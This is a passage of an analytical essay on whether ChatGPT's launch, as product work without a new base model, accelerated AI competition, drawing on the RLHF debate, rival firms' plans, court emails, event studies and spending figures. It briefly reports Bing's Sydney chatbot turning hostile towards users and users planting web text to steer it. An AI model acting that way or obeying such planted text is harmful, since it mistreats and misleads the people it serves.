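OpenAI's own GPT-4 was already ahead of ChatGPT's model when ChatGPT launched. Few people outside OpenAI had seen it, but many expected it. In the week of the launch, rumours about GPT-4 were going round NeurIPS, a large AI research conference in New Orleans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022). The Decoder reported speculation that GPT-4 would come out in the first quarter of 2023, as it did.

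Google also had large language models, including PaLM and a conversational model called LaMDA, but had kept both from general use. ChatGPT may well have been the best chatbot available to the public in December 2022, as Roose thought, but that depended on which models companies had chosen to release. Its model was no more capable than the best one that already existed.

### Two releases in one week

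On Monday 28 November 2022, OpenAI released text-davinci-003 to developers at the same price as the previous model. That Wednesday, it released ChatGPT to the public for free. Both models belong to the GPT-3.5 series and OpenAI had tuned both with RLHF, so the two releases came close to being an experiment on the value of a chat interface.

People who already used OpenAI's playground liked the model that the company released two days before ChatGPT. TechRadar's *GPT-3 is making even more art obsolete* describes the release as quiet and reports that users had the model explain Einstein's theory of relativity in verse, then rewrite the poem in the style of Keats. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, praised it on Twitter. Nothing suggests that it was about to reach a mass audience. ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release. GPT-3 took two years to reach a million,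 according to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, an overview on the website LifeArchitect.ai, although OpenAI made people join a waiting list for part of that time.

Access and presentation probably made nearly all the difference, with some reservations. Text-davinci-003 had been out for only two days when ChatGPT launched, and after that anyone curious about OpenAI's technology went to ChatGPT. The models also differed, since only ChatGPT had learned from sample conversations, which Fedus credited heavily. And some early users felt a difference in the model itself. One commenter on Christiano's post had run small tests of whether text-davinci-002 could pass for human. The results were poor, and the commenter found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on its first day. Another, who had experimented with GPT-3 the month before, thought the two interfaces were about equally convenient but was struck that ChatGPT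 kept track of a conversation for longer.

Those commenters were comparing ChatGPT with older models, so some of what they noticed may already have been present in text-davinci-003. A cleaner experiment would offer both of that week's models on the same free chat page and assign each to a random half of the visitors. Without that experiment, we can only make a judgement about how much of ChatGPT's success came from the chat window, the price or the sample conversations. But all three are product work as defined here, because none involved a new base model.

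### Was RLHF the breakthrough?

Habryka thinks this division misses the real advance. In his exchange with Christiano, he called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and credited it with most of the product's success. Christiano pointed out that this overlooks the new base model, but Habryka's argument can survive the correction. He said that companies had tried to launch chatbots before, and that their biggest problem was bots saying offensive or controversial things. Imitation is an inefficient way to fix this because trainers have to write good examples for every way a conversation can go wrong, whereas with RLHF they only have to mark down the bad answers. If that is what made a chatbot safe enough for a company to release under its own name, then ChatGPT depended on a technical advance that earlier products lacked.

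Reactions to the launch offer some support for this. VentureBeat's reporter had been dismayed by the antisemitic output of Galactica, a model Meta had recently demonstrated, so she asked ChatGPT whether it knew any antisemitic jokes and was happy to find safeguards. Agarwal told Heaven that training on human preferences had led the model to refuse requests automatically.

Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. He believed earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5. Direct comparisons he had seen of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 suggested that RLHF had a real but modest effect. He also doubted that the world would have gone without RLHF for long. He thought Schulman's team would have built it or something equally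 good, and that if nobody had adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well. Habryka replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system by then, excluding Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

The InstructGPT paper compared its largest RLHF model with a model of the same size trained only to imitate human-written answers. Raters preferred the RLHF model 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. That is a larger difference than Christiano's "modest" suggests, but much smaller than the difference between a hit product and a failed one. It is also an average over ordinary requests, while Habryka's argument depends on rare bad answers that get press coverage. Another commenter suggested that the two methods might differ little in how often they produce good answers and more in how well they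 prevent bad ones. Christiano and Habryka could both be partly right, since a company's decision to launch may depend mostly on the bad answers.

Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, became notorious in February 2023 for turning hostile towards users. Habryka relied on a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, he argued, Sydney was made with the next best method and was "economically unviable". Christiano accepted the guess but thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. He pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and the early LaMDA did not, though neither had been through RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data might be the explanation. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to repair Sydney with more imitation and no RLHF, its failures would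 remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

Sydney was a poor test. It could read web pages, which ChatGPT could not, and users were planting text online to steer it. It also ran on a different model. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing used "one of our next-generation models", which Microsoft had customised for search, and many people assumed this was GPT-4. Nobody in the exchange knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it. Sydney does make it plausible that a stronger base model can yield a worse product. This fits both Habryka's view that tuning matters commercially and Christiano's view that careless work explains the failure.

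Whoever is right about Sydney, RLHF cannot explain why ChatGPT became a sensation when it did. OpenAI had used RLHF on InstructGPT and published the method ten months before ChatGPT, and text-davinci-003 was also trained with it. At most, RLHF was necessary for a chatbot that millions of people could use without constant scandal, but it was not enough to attract them.

Premise 3 therefore holds for ChatGPT if capability means what an expert can get a model to do. OpenAI pretrained no new base model for the launch, the extra tuning cost little, and the company already had a stronger model that it had not released. The premise fails if capability means what an untrained person can get from a model by asking, because ChatGPT was a large improvement in that respect. The argument for neutrality needs only the first sense, because it is about how soon much more powerful systems arrive. But a defender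 who relies on that sense can't attribute the reaction to ChatGPT to progress at the frontier. If Google, Microsoft or Meta changed their plans for training powerful models because of the launch, they were responding to a product.

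## What rival companies did and what they had already planned

After a rival's success, a company may start a new project, hurry one it had already planned, or announce one that was nearly ready. These look much the same in a press release, so telling them apart requires evidence from before ChatGPT's launch. Two American court cases have produced some. In one, the US government sued Google over its dominance of internet search. In the other, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, alleging that they had abandoned their non-profit mission. Microsoft was also a defendant.

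Both cases revealed emails that executives wrote years before ChatGPT. GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them from Musk's lawsuit, and cautions that his side chose the latest batch to support his claims. Such documents can prove that a plan existed by a certain date, but a missing document is only weak evidence that there was no plan. We also learn far more from them about Microsoft than about anyone else. Much of the evidence about Google comes from journalism that relies on unnamed insiders.

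### Google

When Google announced its conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, it warned that people could misuse the model and that it might repeat biased or misleading information. Before ChatGPT came out, Google let a few novelists try a writing assistant based on LaMDA. One of them, Robin Sloan, found it of little use for his work but believed Google was being thoughtful and cautious, according to O'Brien (2023), in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle…*.

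About four weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that Google did not want people to use its models to produce material "en masse without any controls", at least "not at this stage". He didn't think it would be responsible for Google "to be the people driving that". This is the best single piece of evidence about Google's plans, because a named executive said it on the record before the launch gave him a reason to defend Google's caution.

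Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Search brought in $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, according to Kahn, and wrong answers from a chatbot could damage trust in the search engine. In the first week after the launch, Carpenter (2022) wrote in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had little to gain from rushing out a product that might reduce its revenue. Caution and self-interest were both reasons to wait, so Google's decision to wait doesn't show which mattered more.

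Google's managers seem to have changed their minds within about three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, by the time the New York Times reported the "code red". Kahn relays further Times reporting, which cites an internal presentation and unnamed insiders, that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held meetings to redefine the company's AI strategy. Google planned to release 20 new AI products within the year, demonstrate a version of search with a chat interface, and "recalibrate" the amount of risk it was willing to take. In late January CNBC reported that one AI team had been asked in an internal memo to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. Google would not confirm to O'Brien that it was working on a public chatbot, but announced Bard a few days later.

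The word "recalibrate" describes a change of policy, not of technology. Google already had the technology to build Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. The 20 products must also have included much existing work, since no company invents that many in a few weeks. ChatGPT's launch therefore did not start Google's chatbot effort, but it very probably hastened the release. Ghahramani's "not at this stage" suggests that Google would have released something eventually, but doesn't indicate when.

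Ghahramani's other phrase fits a more charitable reading. He objected to Google leading the way, and once another company had done so on 30 November 2022, Google could release a chatbot without contradicting him. The economic model of Choi and colleagues allows for this kind of waiting, but a firm that waited in order to learn would take time to study the results. A "code red" three weeks after the launch looks more like fear of losing customers, and the presentation mentioned a greater appetite for risk, not new evidence that the risk was small.

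The merger of Google's two main AI laboratories is harder to reconcile with strategic neutrality than Bard, which was still product work. In April 2023 Google combined Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, and assigned the new unit to build a more powerful family of models, later called Gemini. Until then the two had trained large models separately. Pichai said that pooling their staff and computing power would speed up Google's progress in AI.

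Google's decision to merge its two laboratories concerned frontier models. It came within five months of ChatGPT's launch and five weeks after GPT-4's, which gave Google a reason to worry about capability as well as products. Both laboratories were already training some of the world's largest models, and nothing public shows whether Google had discussed a merger before ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT plausibly hastened the merger, but the evidence is mostly the timing.

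### Microsoft

Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, so it was not a rival in the same sense as Google, but its interest in OpenAI had grown out of a rivalry. In early 2018, Microsoft's executives were unenthusiastic. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used to train models), and the head of Microsoft's AI research had seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough.

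By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind. In an email to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, he wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. The email, which became public through the antitrust case against Google, shows that fear of a competitor was already driving large investments three years before ChatGPT. It also gives some support to premise 2, since Scott was alarmed by Google's ability to train models, not by a product.

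The best-known event in Microsoft's response to ChatGPT is the investment of January 2023, worth up to $10 billion. Court records show that it was not a response at all, at least to begin with:

| Date | Step | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | Public announcement |
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more, without announcing it | Court filings |
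| April 2022 | Nadella writes about the partnership as Microsoft prepares to invest another $10 billion | Email shown at trial |
| Summer 2022 | The two companies negotiate | GeekWire's account of the filings |
| October 2022 | Newspapers report "advanced talks" | Unnamed sources |
| January 2023 | The companies announce the investment | Public announcement |

In an April 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, GeekWire reported from the trial. IBM had relied on the young Microsoft for its personal computers' software, and Microsoft later overtook it. By the autumn, the press knew that OpenAI was in talks to raise money from Microsoft. The Information's *OpenAI, Valued at Nearly $20 Billion, in Advanced Talks with Microsoft* cited one person familiar with the talks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to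 raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) noted that the Wall Street Journal had reported the talks the same day and that the amount was unclear. By October 2022, Musk was texting Altman to accuse him of "a bait and switch", according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. The Next Web connects Musk's texts from late 2022 with the news of Microsoft's funding.

The launch may still have affected whether the deal went through, or on what terms. Mira Murati, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote in her notes at the time that the company's most-cited goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify the next investment of as much as $10 billion. Murati confirmed under oath that Altman had called the target important for keeping Microsoft's money. But financial documents that Kahn saw projected OpenAI's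 2022 revenue at just under $30 million.

If the target was for that year, OpenAI was going to miss it by more than two thirds. Microsoft may have dropped the condition before the launch, as the advanced talks in October suggest, or it may have accepted ChatGPT's popularity as a substitute for revenue. A draft of the agreement from October or November would largely settle this. The size of the investment probably did not change, because Murati's testimony already puts it at up to $10 billion in 2022.

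The final terms favoured Microsoft. According to Kahn, it was to receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made $92 billion. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. He also called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. Much of Microsoft's contribution to frontier AI therefore depended on a commitment made before ChatGPT launched.

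Microsoft had also begun work on the new Bing before ChatGPT's launch. It was already selling GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on an OpenAI model, and had put OpenAI's image generator into Bing. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing's engineering at Microsoft, wrote in February 2023 that OpenAI had shown his team its next language model the previous summer, and that the team then began looking for ways to use it in search. He had some reason to show that the product was not rushed, but the timing supports his account, because Microsoft presented the new Bing only ten weeks after ChatGPT came out.

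The launch seems to have affected how hard Microsoft pushed. In mid-January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT, adding that "sooner is best". About two weeks later he asked how many subscribers it had. Altman replied that legal issues had delayed the subscription and that ChatGPT had six million daily users, the most OpenAI could serve. He said the company had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. (The six million is close to the five million daily visits that insiders reported to Roose, and less than half of the estimate based on website traffic.) After presenting the new Bing, Nadella said in an interview that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

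Microsoft's investment and its work on Bing predate ChatGPT, and the launch mainly revealed them to the public. The launch probably hastened the Bing release, and the texts show that it hastened efforts to earn money from ChatGPT. Nobody has yet produced a document in which Microsoft orders chips for training because of the launch. But investors and rivals who saw the January announcement could not have known how old the plan was, and some may have taken the announcement as proof that ChatGPT had started a race.

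### Anthropic

Anthropic could have launched a chatbot before OpenAI did. In March 2023 it wrote that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. About a dozen researchers and other staff, many from safety teams, had left OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, and some former employees told Kahn that OpenAI's turn towards products played a role in the departures.

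Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller explanation on a podcast three years later, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He said the company was worried that a release would start an arms race and leave it too little time, and that the decision not to release was "very commercially expensive". This account comes from Anthropic and makes the company look good, but Anthropic had told the main part of it by March 2023, so Amodei did not invent that part in 2026.

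Anthropic's sacrifice in waiting also looks larger now than it could have in 2022. Even OpenAI's staff expected little from a chatbot then, so Anthropic was giving up something that hardly anyone thought valuable. As a young company, it might have had other reasons to wait, such as too few chips to serve millions of users.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses the delay as a case study. Helen Toner, one of its authors, sat on OpenAI's board. The paper is about costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or breaks its word. A company that cares nothing for safety can still promise to be careful, but it is less likely to give up money for the sake of the promise. CSET lists four ways to make a signal costly:

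- Tying hands means making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as with money spent on testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a company agrees to continuing inspections.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back over time, as it might with an investment in models that are easier to interpret.

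Toner and her co-authors count Claude's delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic was giving up future revenue. They argue that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to set off. The paper was reportedly one source of tension between Altman and the board that dismissed him in November 2023 (Axios, 2023).

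Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude could not have reassured rivals in 2022, because the company told the public about the model only after ChatGPT had come out. By then, people could still learn something about Anthropic's character from the delay.

If OpenAI heard about Claude in 2022, the news may have hastened ChatGPT's release. In their Atlantic article, Hao and Warzel reported that rumours of a coming Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI that autumn, shortly before its leaders ordered staff to release their own. They relied on anonymous people who had been at the company, and their account fits Roose's report that executives feared being upstaged. If it is right, Anthropic helped bring about the launch just by having a chatbot it might release, and its restraint bought less time than Amodei's version implies.

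Anthropic's restraint still had some value. A laboratory that trains a powerful model without publicising it probably adds less to a race than one that releases it, and Google declared its "code red" after ChatGPT launched, not over rumours about Claude. But the quiet laboratory probably adds more than one that never trains such a model, since people talk and change jobs. The rumours also make ChatGPT's launch a less clear counterexample to strategic neutrality. OpenAI was apparently reacting to a possible product, as neutrality's critics would expect, but that product was possible only because Anthropic had trained a new model.

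Anthropic released Claude to the public on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic had held Claude back before ChatGPT's launch, mainly to avoid starting a race, and that reason no longer applied once the race had begun. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, saying it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described the change as dropping a "veneer of safety".

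### Meta and Baidu

Meta had been quicker than Google to release language models to the public. Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot in August 2022. In November it put Galactica, a model for scientific writing, online, and took the public demonstration down after three days of criticism. Both had far smaller audiences than ChatGPT, and Galactica may well have made Meta more cautious for a time.

Meta began developing LLaMA before ChatGPT launched, although it released the models to researchers afterwards, in February 2023. In its paper on the models, Meta estimates that developing them occupied 2,048 Nvidia chips for about five months, so the work must have started by about late September 2022, two months before the launch. ChatGPT may still have influenced when and how Meta released LLaMA. A few days after the release, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced a new group at Meta to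 build generative AI into its products. The launch probably prompted or hastened that step, which was again product work.

Baidu, the largest Chinese search company, had been training its Ernie language models since 2019. On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, it announced that it would release a chatbot named Ernie Bot. In March it presented the chatbot in recorded rather than live demonstrations, which suggests haste, and it opened the service to the general public only at the end of August. Baidu has published nothing comparable to the Microsoft emails, so the evidence is almost entirely the sequence of events, which suggests that Baidu already had its own models and brought forward a product.

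### Did companies shorten their safety reviews?

*Decoding Intentions*, by Toner and her co-authors, says that OpenAI's competitors tried to speed up or get around their internal safety and ethics reviews after ChatGPT's release. It gives the example of a "green lane" at Google that let products through review more quickly. The green lane and the plan to "recalibrate" risk are the most direct evidence that the launch made a rival company less careful. Google's spokesperson told O'Brien that the company was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was helpful and safe.

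The two accounts are compatible. A company can shorten a review with little loss by hiring more reviewers or removing delays, but it can also shorten one by asking fewer questions. No public record shows what Google's reviewers stopped checking, if anything. The concerns Google had raised about LaMDA were misuse, bias and false information, which are problems of present-day chatbots. Nobody has documented that the "green lane" also made Google more willing to accept greater dangers.

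The pattern that people attribute to ChatGPT, in which a rival's product leads a company to loosen its standards, may have appeared within OpenAI some months earlier. OpenAI had limited access to its image generator, DALL-E 2, because it feared misuse. A former employee told Kahn that the company quickly lifted these limits once the rival image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion came out. OpenAI said it allowed wider use only after careful testing had made it confident in its safeguards. Neither account is conclusive, since the employee is anonymous and OpenAI has its reputation to consider.

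There is no sign, however, that competition cut short the testing of GPT-4, the most powerful model involved. OpenAI tested it for months and released it with a system card, a long document on the model's risks and what the company had done about them. It did not bring the planned release forward in response to the uproar over ChatGPT. But OpenAI was in the lead and had less reason to hurry than Google did.

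People have testified under oath about shortcuts at OpenAI itself. Murati said that Altman once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…*). According to The Next Web, Tasha McCauley, a former board member, told the jury about what sounds like the same incident and connected it with the launch in India of GPT-4 Turbo, which came out about a year after ChatGPT. The testimony counts against OpenAI's own standards of review, but it doesn't cover rivals, and neither woman is reported to have blamed competition.

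OpenAI released ChatGPT without the board's knowledge. Toner and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice and learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen this way. Toner was not surprised, but thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate procedures for decisions that could affect its mission. Altman answered that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, and described the release as a "research preview" of existing technology. He was right that the technology already existed. Whether that made the release too minor to need the board's attention depends on whether product work is strategically neutral, and OpenAI's managers had in effect decided that question before the directors knew about the release.

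## Stock prices, spending and computing power before and after

Researchers have to infer the launch's effect on share prices and spending from timing. These figures cover thousands of companies but don't show the reasons behind decisions, which emails and leaks reveal for only a few managers. Timing is fairly good evidence for share prices, which move within days of a surprise, but much weaker evidence for data centres, which take years to plan and build.

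### Share prices after the launch

An event study estimates what a piece of news was worth to a company's shareholders. The share price would have moved a little anyway, so the researcher first works out by how much. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market rises 1% on the day of the news. The expected return is 1.2%. If the share actually rises 2%, the other 0.8% is the abnormal return. In symbols,

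abnormal return = *R* − *β* × *R*_m

where *R* is the share's return that day, *R*_m is the market's return, and *β* is the share's past sensitivity to the market. Adding up the abnormal returns over a short window gives the estimated effect. The method requires that the news surprised investors and that nothing else in the window affected the same shares. ChatGPT meets the requirement of surprise unusually well, since its success astonished even the people who built it.

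Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, applied the method to American firms, which they ranked by how much of their employees' work generative AI could help with. (Generative AI produces text, images or other content.) They worked as follows:

1. They took 19,265 descriptions of work tasks, covering 923 occupations, and had a language model judge whether ChatGPT could help people do each task more effectively.
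2. They averaged the results for each occupation. White-collar jobs had an exposure of 40%, compared with 9% for blue-collar and service jobs.
3. They gave each listed firm a score based on the jobs its employees hold, using millions of public career profiles.
4. They sorted the firms into five groups by score and calculated the return on a portfolio that buys the most exposed group and sells the least exposed group short, which means betting that its shares will do worse.

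Over the eleven trading days from 30 November to 14 December 2022, this portfolio gained 0.44% a day after adjusting for the market, or almost 5% in all. The gain did not reverse over the following three months. As a placebo test, Eisfeldt and colleagues repeated the calculation for the periods just before and just after the window and found no significant gap. They found a similar gap when they compared firms within the same industry, so differences between industries don't fully explain the result.

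On the day of the launch, share prices jumped after Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, said that the central bank might slow its interest-rate rises as soon as December. Lower rates tend to help companies whose profits lie far in the future, and many of these employ programmers and analysts. The study's adjustments should remove much of this effect. When Eisfeldt and colleagues allowed for five standard factors, including firms' size and profitability, the gain fell only to 0.35% a day. It was 0.38% when they also left out the technology sector. Still, a single two-week period can't establish that the movement had only one cause.

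Developers had been paying to use GPT-3.5 models for months by then. If shareholders had understood what those models could do, they should have learned little from a free chat page. So their reaction is good evidence of the mismatch in perceptions that Christiano described. It also shows that a product can correct that mismatch among people with a lot of money.

But these investors were mostly betting on companies that might use AI, and their money did not pay for anyone to train a model. In his *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"* (2025), Dessaint notes that the exposed firms' earnings rose but perhaps not their revenues, and that analysts raised their forecasts of earnings but not of sales. This fits an expectation that firms would save on labour. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do train frontier models, were not publicly traded, so the study can't show how the launch affected their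 value.

Firms that sell AI-related products, such as chips and cloud computing, also gained during the two weeks. These gains are more relevant to neutrality, but some of the evidence is weak. Eisfeldt and colleagues used four measures to identify these firms, and one was an August 2023 Goldman Sachs list of companies whose shares had already done well. Nvidia, the main maker of chips for training AI, more than doubled in value between January and September 2023, but that period includes the release of GPT-4.

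Investors also seem to have reacted to GPT-4. The portfolio rose again in early March 2023, shortly before the model's release, and Eisfeldt and Schubert later wrote that the gap between exposed and unexposed firms widened as GPT-4 showed more of what the technology could do. An event study can't measure this second rise properly, because people had been expecting GPT-4 for months.

More recent releases allow a rough comparison. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 29 model releases by five leading developers and 36 by other companies. Their data start in January 2024, which excludes ChatGPT's launch. They measured AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 models, and ranked firms by how closely their share prices had followed growth in that use. In the five days after a leading developer's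 release, the highest-ranked firms beat the lowest-ranked by 1.7%. After adjustment for standard factors, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had smaller effects.

This is limited support for premise 2, that plans change with models and not with products, because a release usually brings a new model and a new product at once. The 1.7% is not directly comparable with the 5% after ChatGPT's launch, because the two studies rank firms differently and use windows of different lengths. Sensitive firms also did better in weeks without a major release, by 0.34% a week compared with 0.60% over all weeks. Investors therefore seem to learn about AI gradually as well as in jumps, and ChatGPT's launch may have been unusual in how much they learned from it in two weeks.

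### Talk and investment in China

Companies may talk about AI after a famous launch without investing in it. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, tested this on about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China, using data from 2018 to mid-2025. Their score for talk combines how often a company's reports mention AI with a vision-language model's rating of how exaggerated the company's presentation slides are. Their score for real investment combines patents on core algorithms, AI assets in the accounts, and the pay of key technical staff.

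Wen and Guo selected firms that had ranked in the top 30% of their industry for talk and the bottom half for investment before 2022. They used a difference-in-differences design, which measures how the gap between these firms and others in the same industry changed after the launch. Relative to the others, these firms' AI talk rose by 0.385 standard deviations and their real investment fell by 0.215. Firms chosen for being extreme usually drift back towards the average, which would have reduced their talk and raised their investment, so the selection method probably doesn't explain the finding. Firms that talked a lot but invested little had also mentioned blockchain and the metaverse unusually often when those were in fashion.

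The fall in investment is relative, however, because Wen and Guo rescaled both scores every quarter to keep the average firm at zero. A firm's score can therefore fall because other firms invested more, and actual AI investment in China may have risen overall after the launch. China also dropped most of its strict Covid controls in December 2022, which could have affected the two groups differently. The study provides little evidence about frontier AI, since it leaves out companies listed elsewhere, such as Baidu. It is mainly a warning against treating a surge of AI announcements as a surge of AI investment.

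### Yearly figures from 2020 to 2026

Five kinds of data are more directly related to the development of AI. The figures for private investment come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. For generative AI in 2022 and 2023, the table uses the report's 2024 edition. The 2024 figure is an upper limit, calculated from the 2025 total, which was more than three times the 2024 total according to the 2026 edition.

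The spending figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres, and capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and computers. The 2022 figure for OpenAI's revenue is the projection that Kahn saw. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the later figures in January 2026. They are annualized rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

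The training compute figures are the largest estimates for any model released each year, made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The capability scores are the best achieved by the end of each year and come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Year | Private AI investment ($bn) | Generative AI part ($bn) | Hyperscaler capital spending ($bn) | OpenAI revenue ($bn) | Largest training run (10²⁴ operations) | Best capability score |
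|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74 | – | 97 | – | 0.3 | – |
| 2021 | 145 | – | 131 | – | 1.2 | 109 |
| 2022 | 113 | about 3 | 159 | under 0.03 | 2.5 | 119 |
| 2023 | 104 | 25 | 154 | 2 | 50 | 126 |
| 2024 | 151 | under 57 | 241 | 6 | 40 | 142 |
| 2025 | 345 | 171 | 416 | over 20 | 500 | 154 |
| 2026 | – | – | 777 (partly forecast) | – | – | – |

### When did spending change?

OpenAI's revenue changed most abruptly, growing more than sixtyfold in about a year. That figure exaggerates the growth because it compares revenue for one full year with the annual rate reached by the end of the next, but the jump would remain after any reasonable correction. Even for revenue, the effect of ChatGPT is hard to separate from that of GPT-4. OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT in February 2023 and gave subscribers access to GPT-4 in March, so from then on many people were paying for a better model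 as well as a chat interface.

Private investment in generative AI grew about eightfold in 2023. Some of the growth began before the launch. In October 2022, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and Jasper, which sold a writing assistant, each raised more than $100 million. The 2023 total may include Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which the two companies began negotiating before the launch.

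Private investment in AI as a whole fell in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch, but investors moved money towards companies like OpenAI. This shift still matters for the frontier, because money that moves from a self-driving car company to a developer of large language models can pay for training one. Much of the fall in the total was probably due to interest rates, which the Federal Reserve raised from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Higher rates make risky start-ups less attractive, so the total might have fallen further without the excitement over chatbots.

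Hyperscalers' capital spending did not rise until 2024. It had grown by about 28% a year between 2020 and 2022, and at that rate would have reached $204 billion in 2023, $261 billion in 2024 and $334 billion in 2025. Actual spending was below this trend in 2023 and 2024 and exceeded it only in 2025. The comparison is crude because the pandemic had inflated spending in the earlier years, but it shows that the surge took time to appear in the totals.

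The totals also combine AI spending with other purchases, so Amazon's cutbacks on warehouses in 2023, after its pandemic expansion, could hide extra spending on AI. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is a clearer measure of spending on AI chips. It rose from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending in April 2023 to $10.3 billion in the next. Buyers usually order these chips months in advance, so many must have decided to buy more in the first months of 2023. That timing fits a reaction to ChatGPT, GPT-4, or both.

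Spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown by 70% a year since March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*. But spending was at a low point then, which makes the growth look faster. The title may also lead readers to credit GPT-4 for the growth, although growth measured from ChatGPT's launch, fifteen weeks earlier, would look much the same.

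Goldman (2026), in *Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year*, puts the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at more than $130 billion in a single quarter, about as much as Vanguard's group spent in all of 2021.

The boom began when interest rates were high, so low rates can't explain it. Investment also grew unevenly among American companies. S&P Global (2026) calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 13% of capital spending by the large companies in the S&P 500 share index in 2020, and 30% in 2025. Large companies could also expand without borrowing much at first. In 2021 those in the index held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital projects, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. They have since spent some of that cash on data centres.

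The launch very probably moved investors' money towards generative AI in 2023 and contributed to the rush for chips. How much it contributed to spending in 2025 and 2026 is much less certain. By then, companies were responding to better models and paying customers, and OpenAI's revenue had grown tenfold since 2023. The launch may have started some of that growth, but the yearly totals don't show what would have happened if GPT-4 had come out first.

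### Did the frontier move faster?

Most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Data on training and capability are therefore better evidence about the frontier than data on spending.

In the table, the largest training run grows twentyfold in 2023, mostly because models are dated by their release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about 21 × 10²⁴ operations. The 2023 figure is for Google's Gemini Ultra, which took a little more than twice as much.

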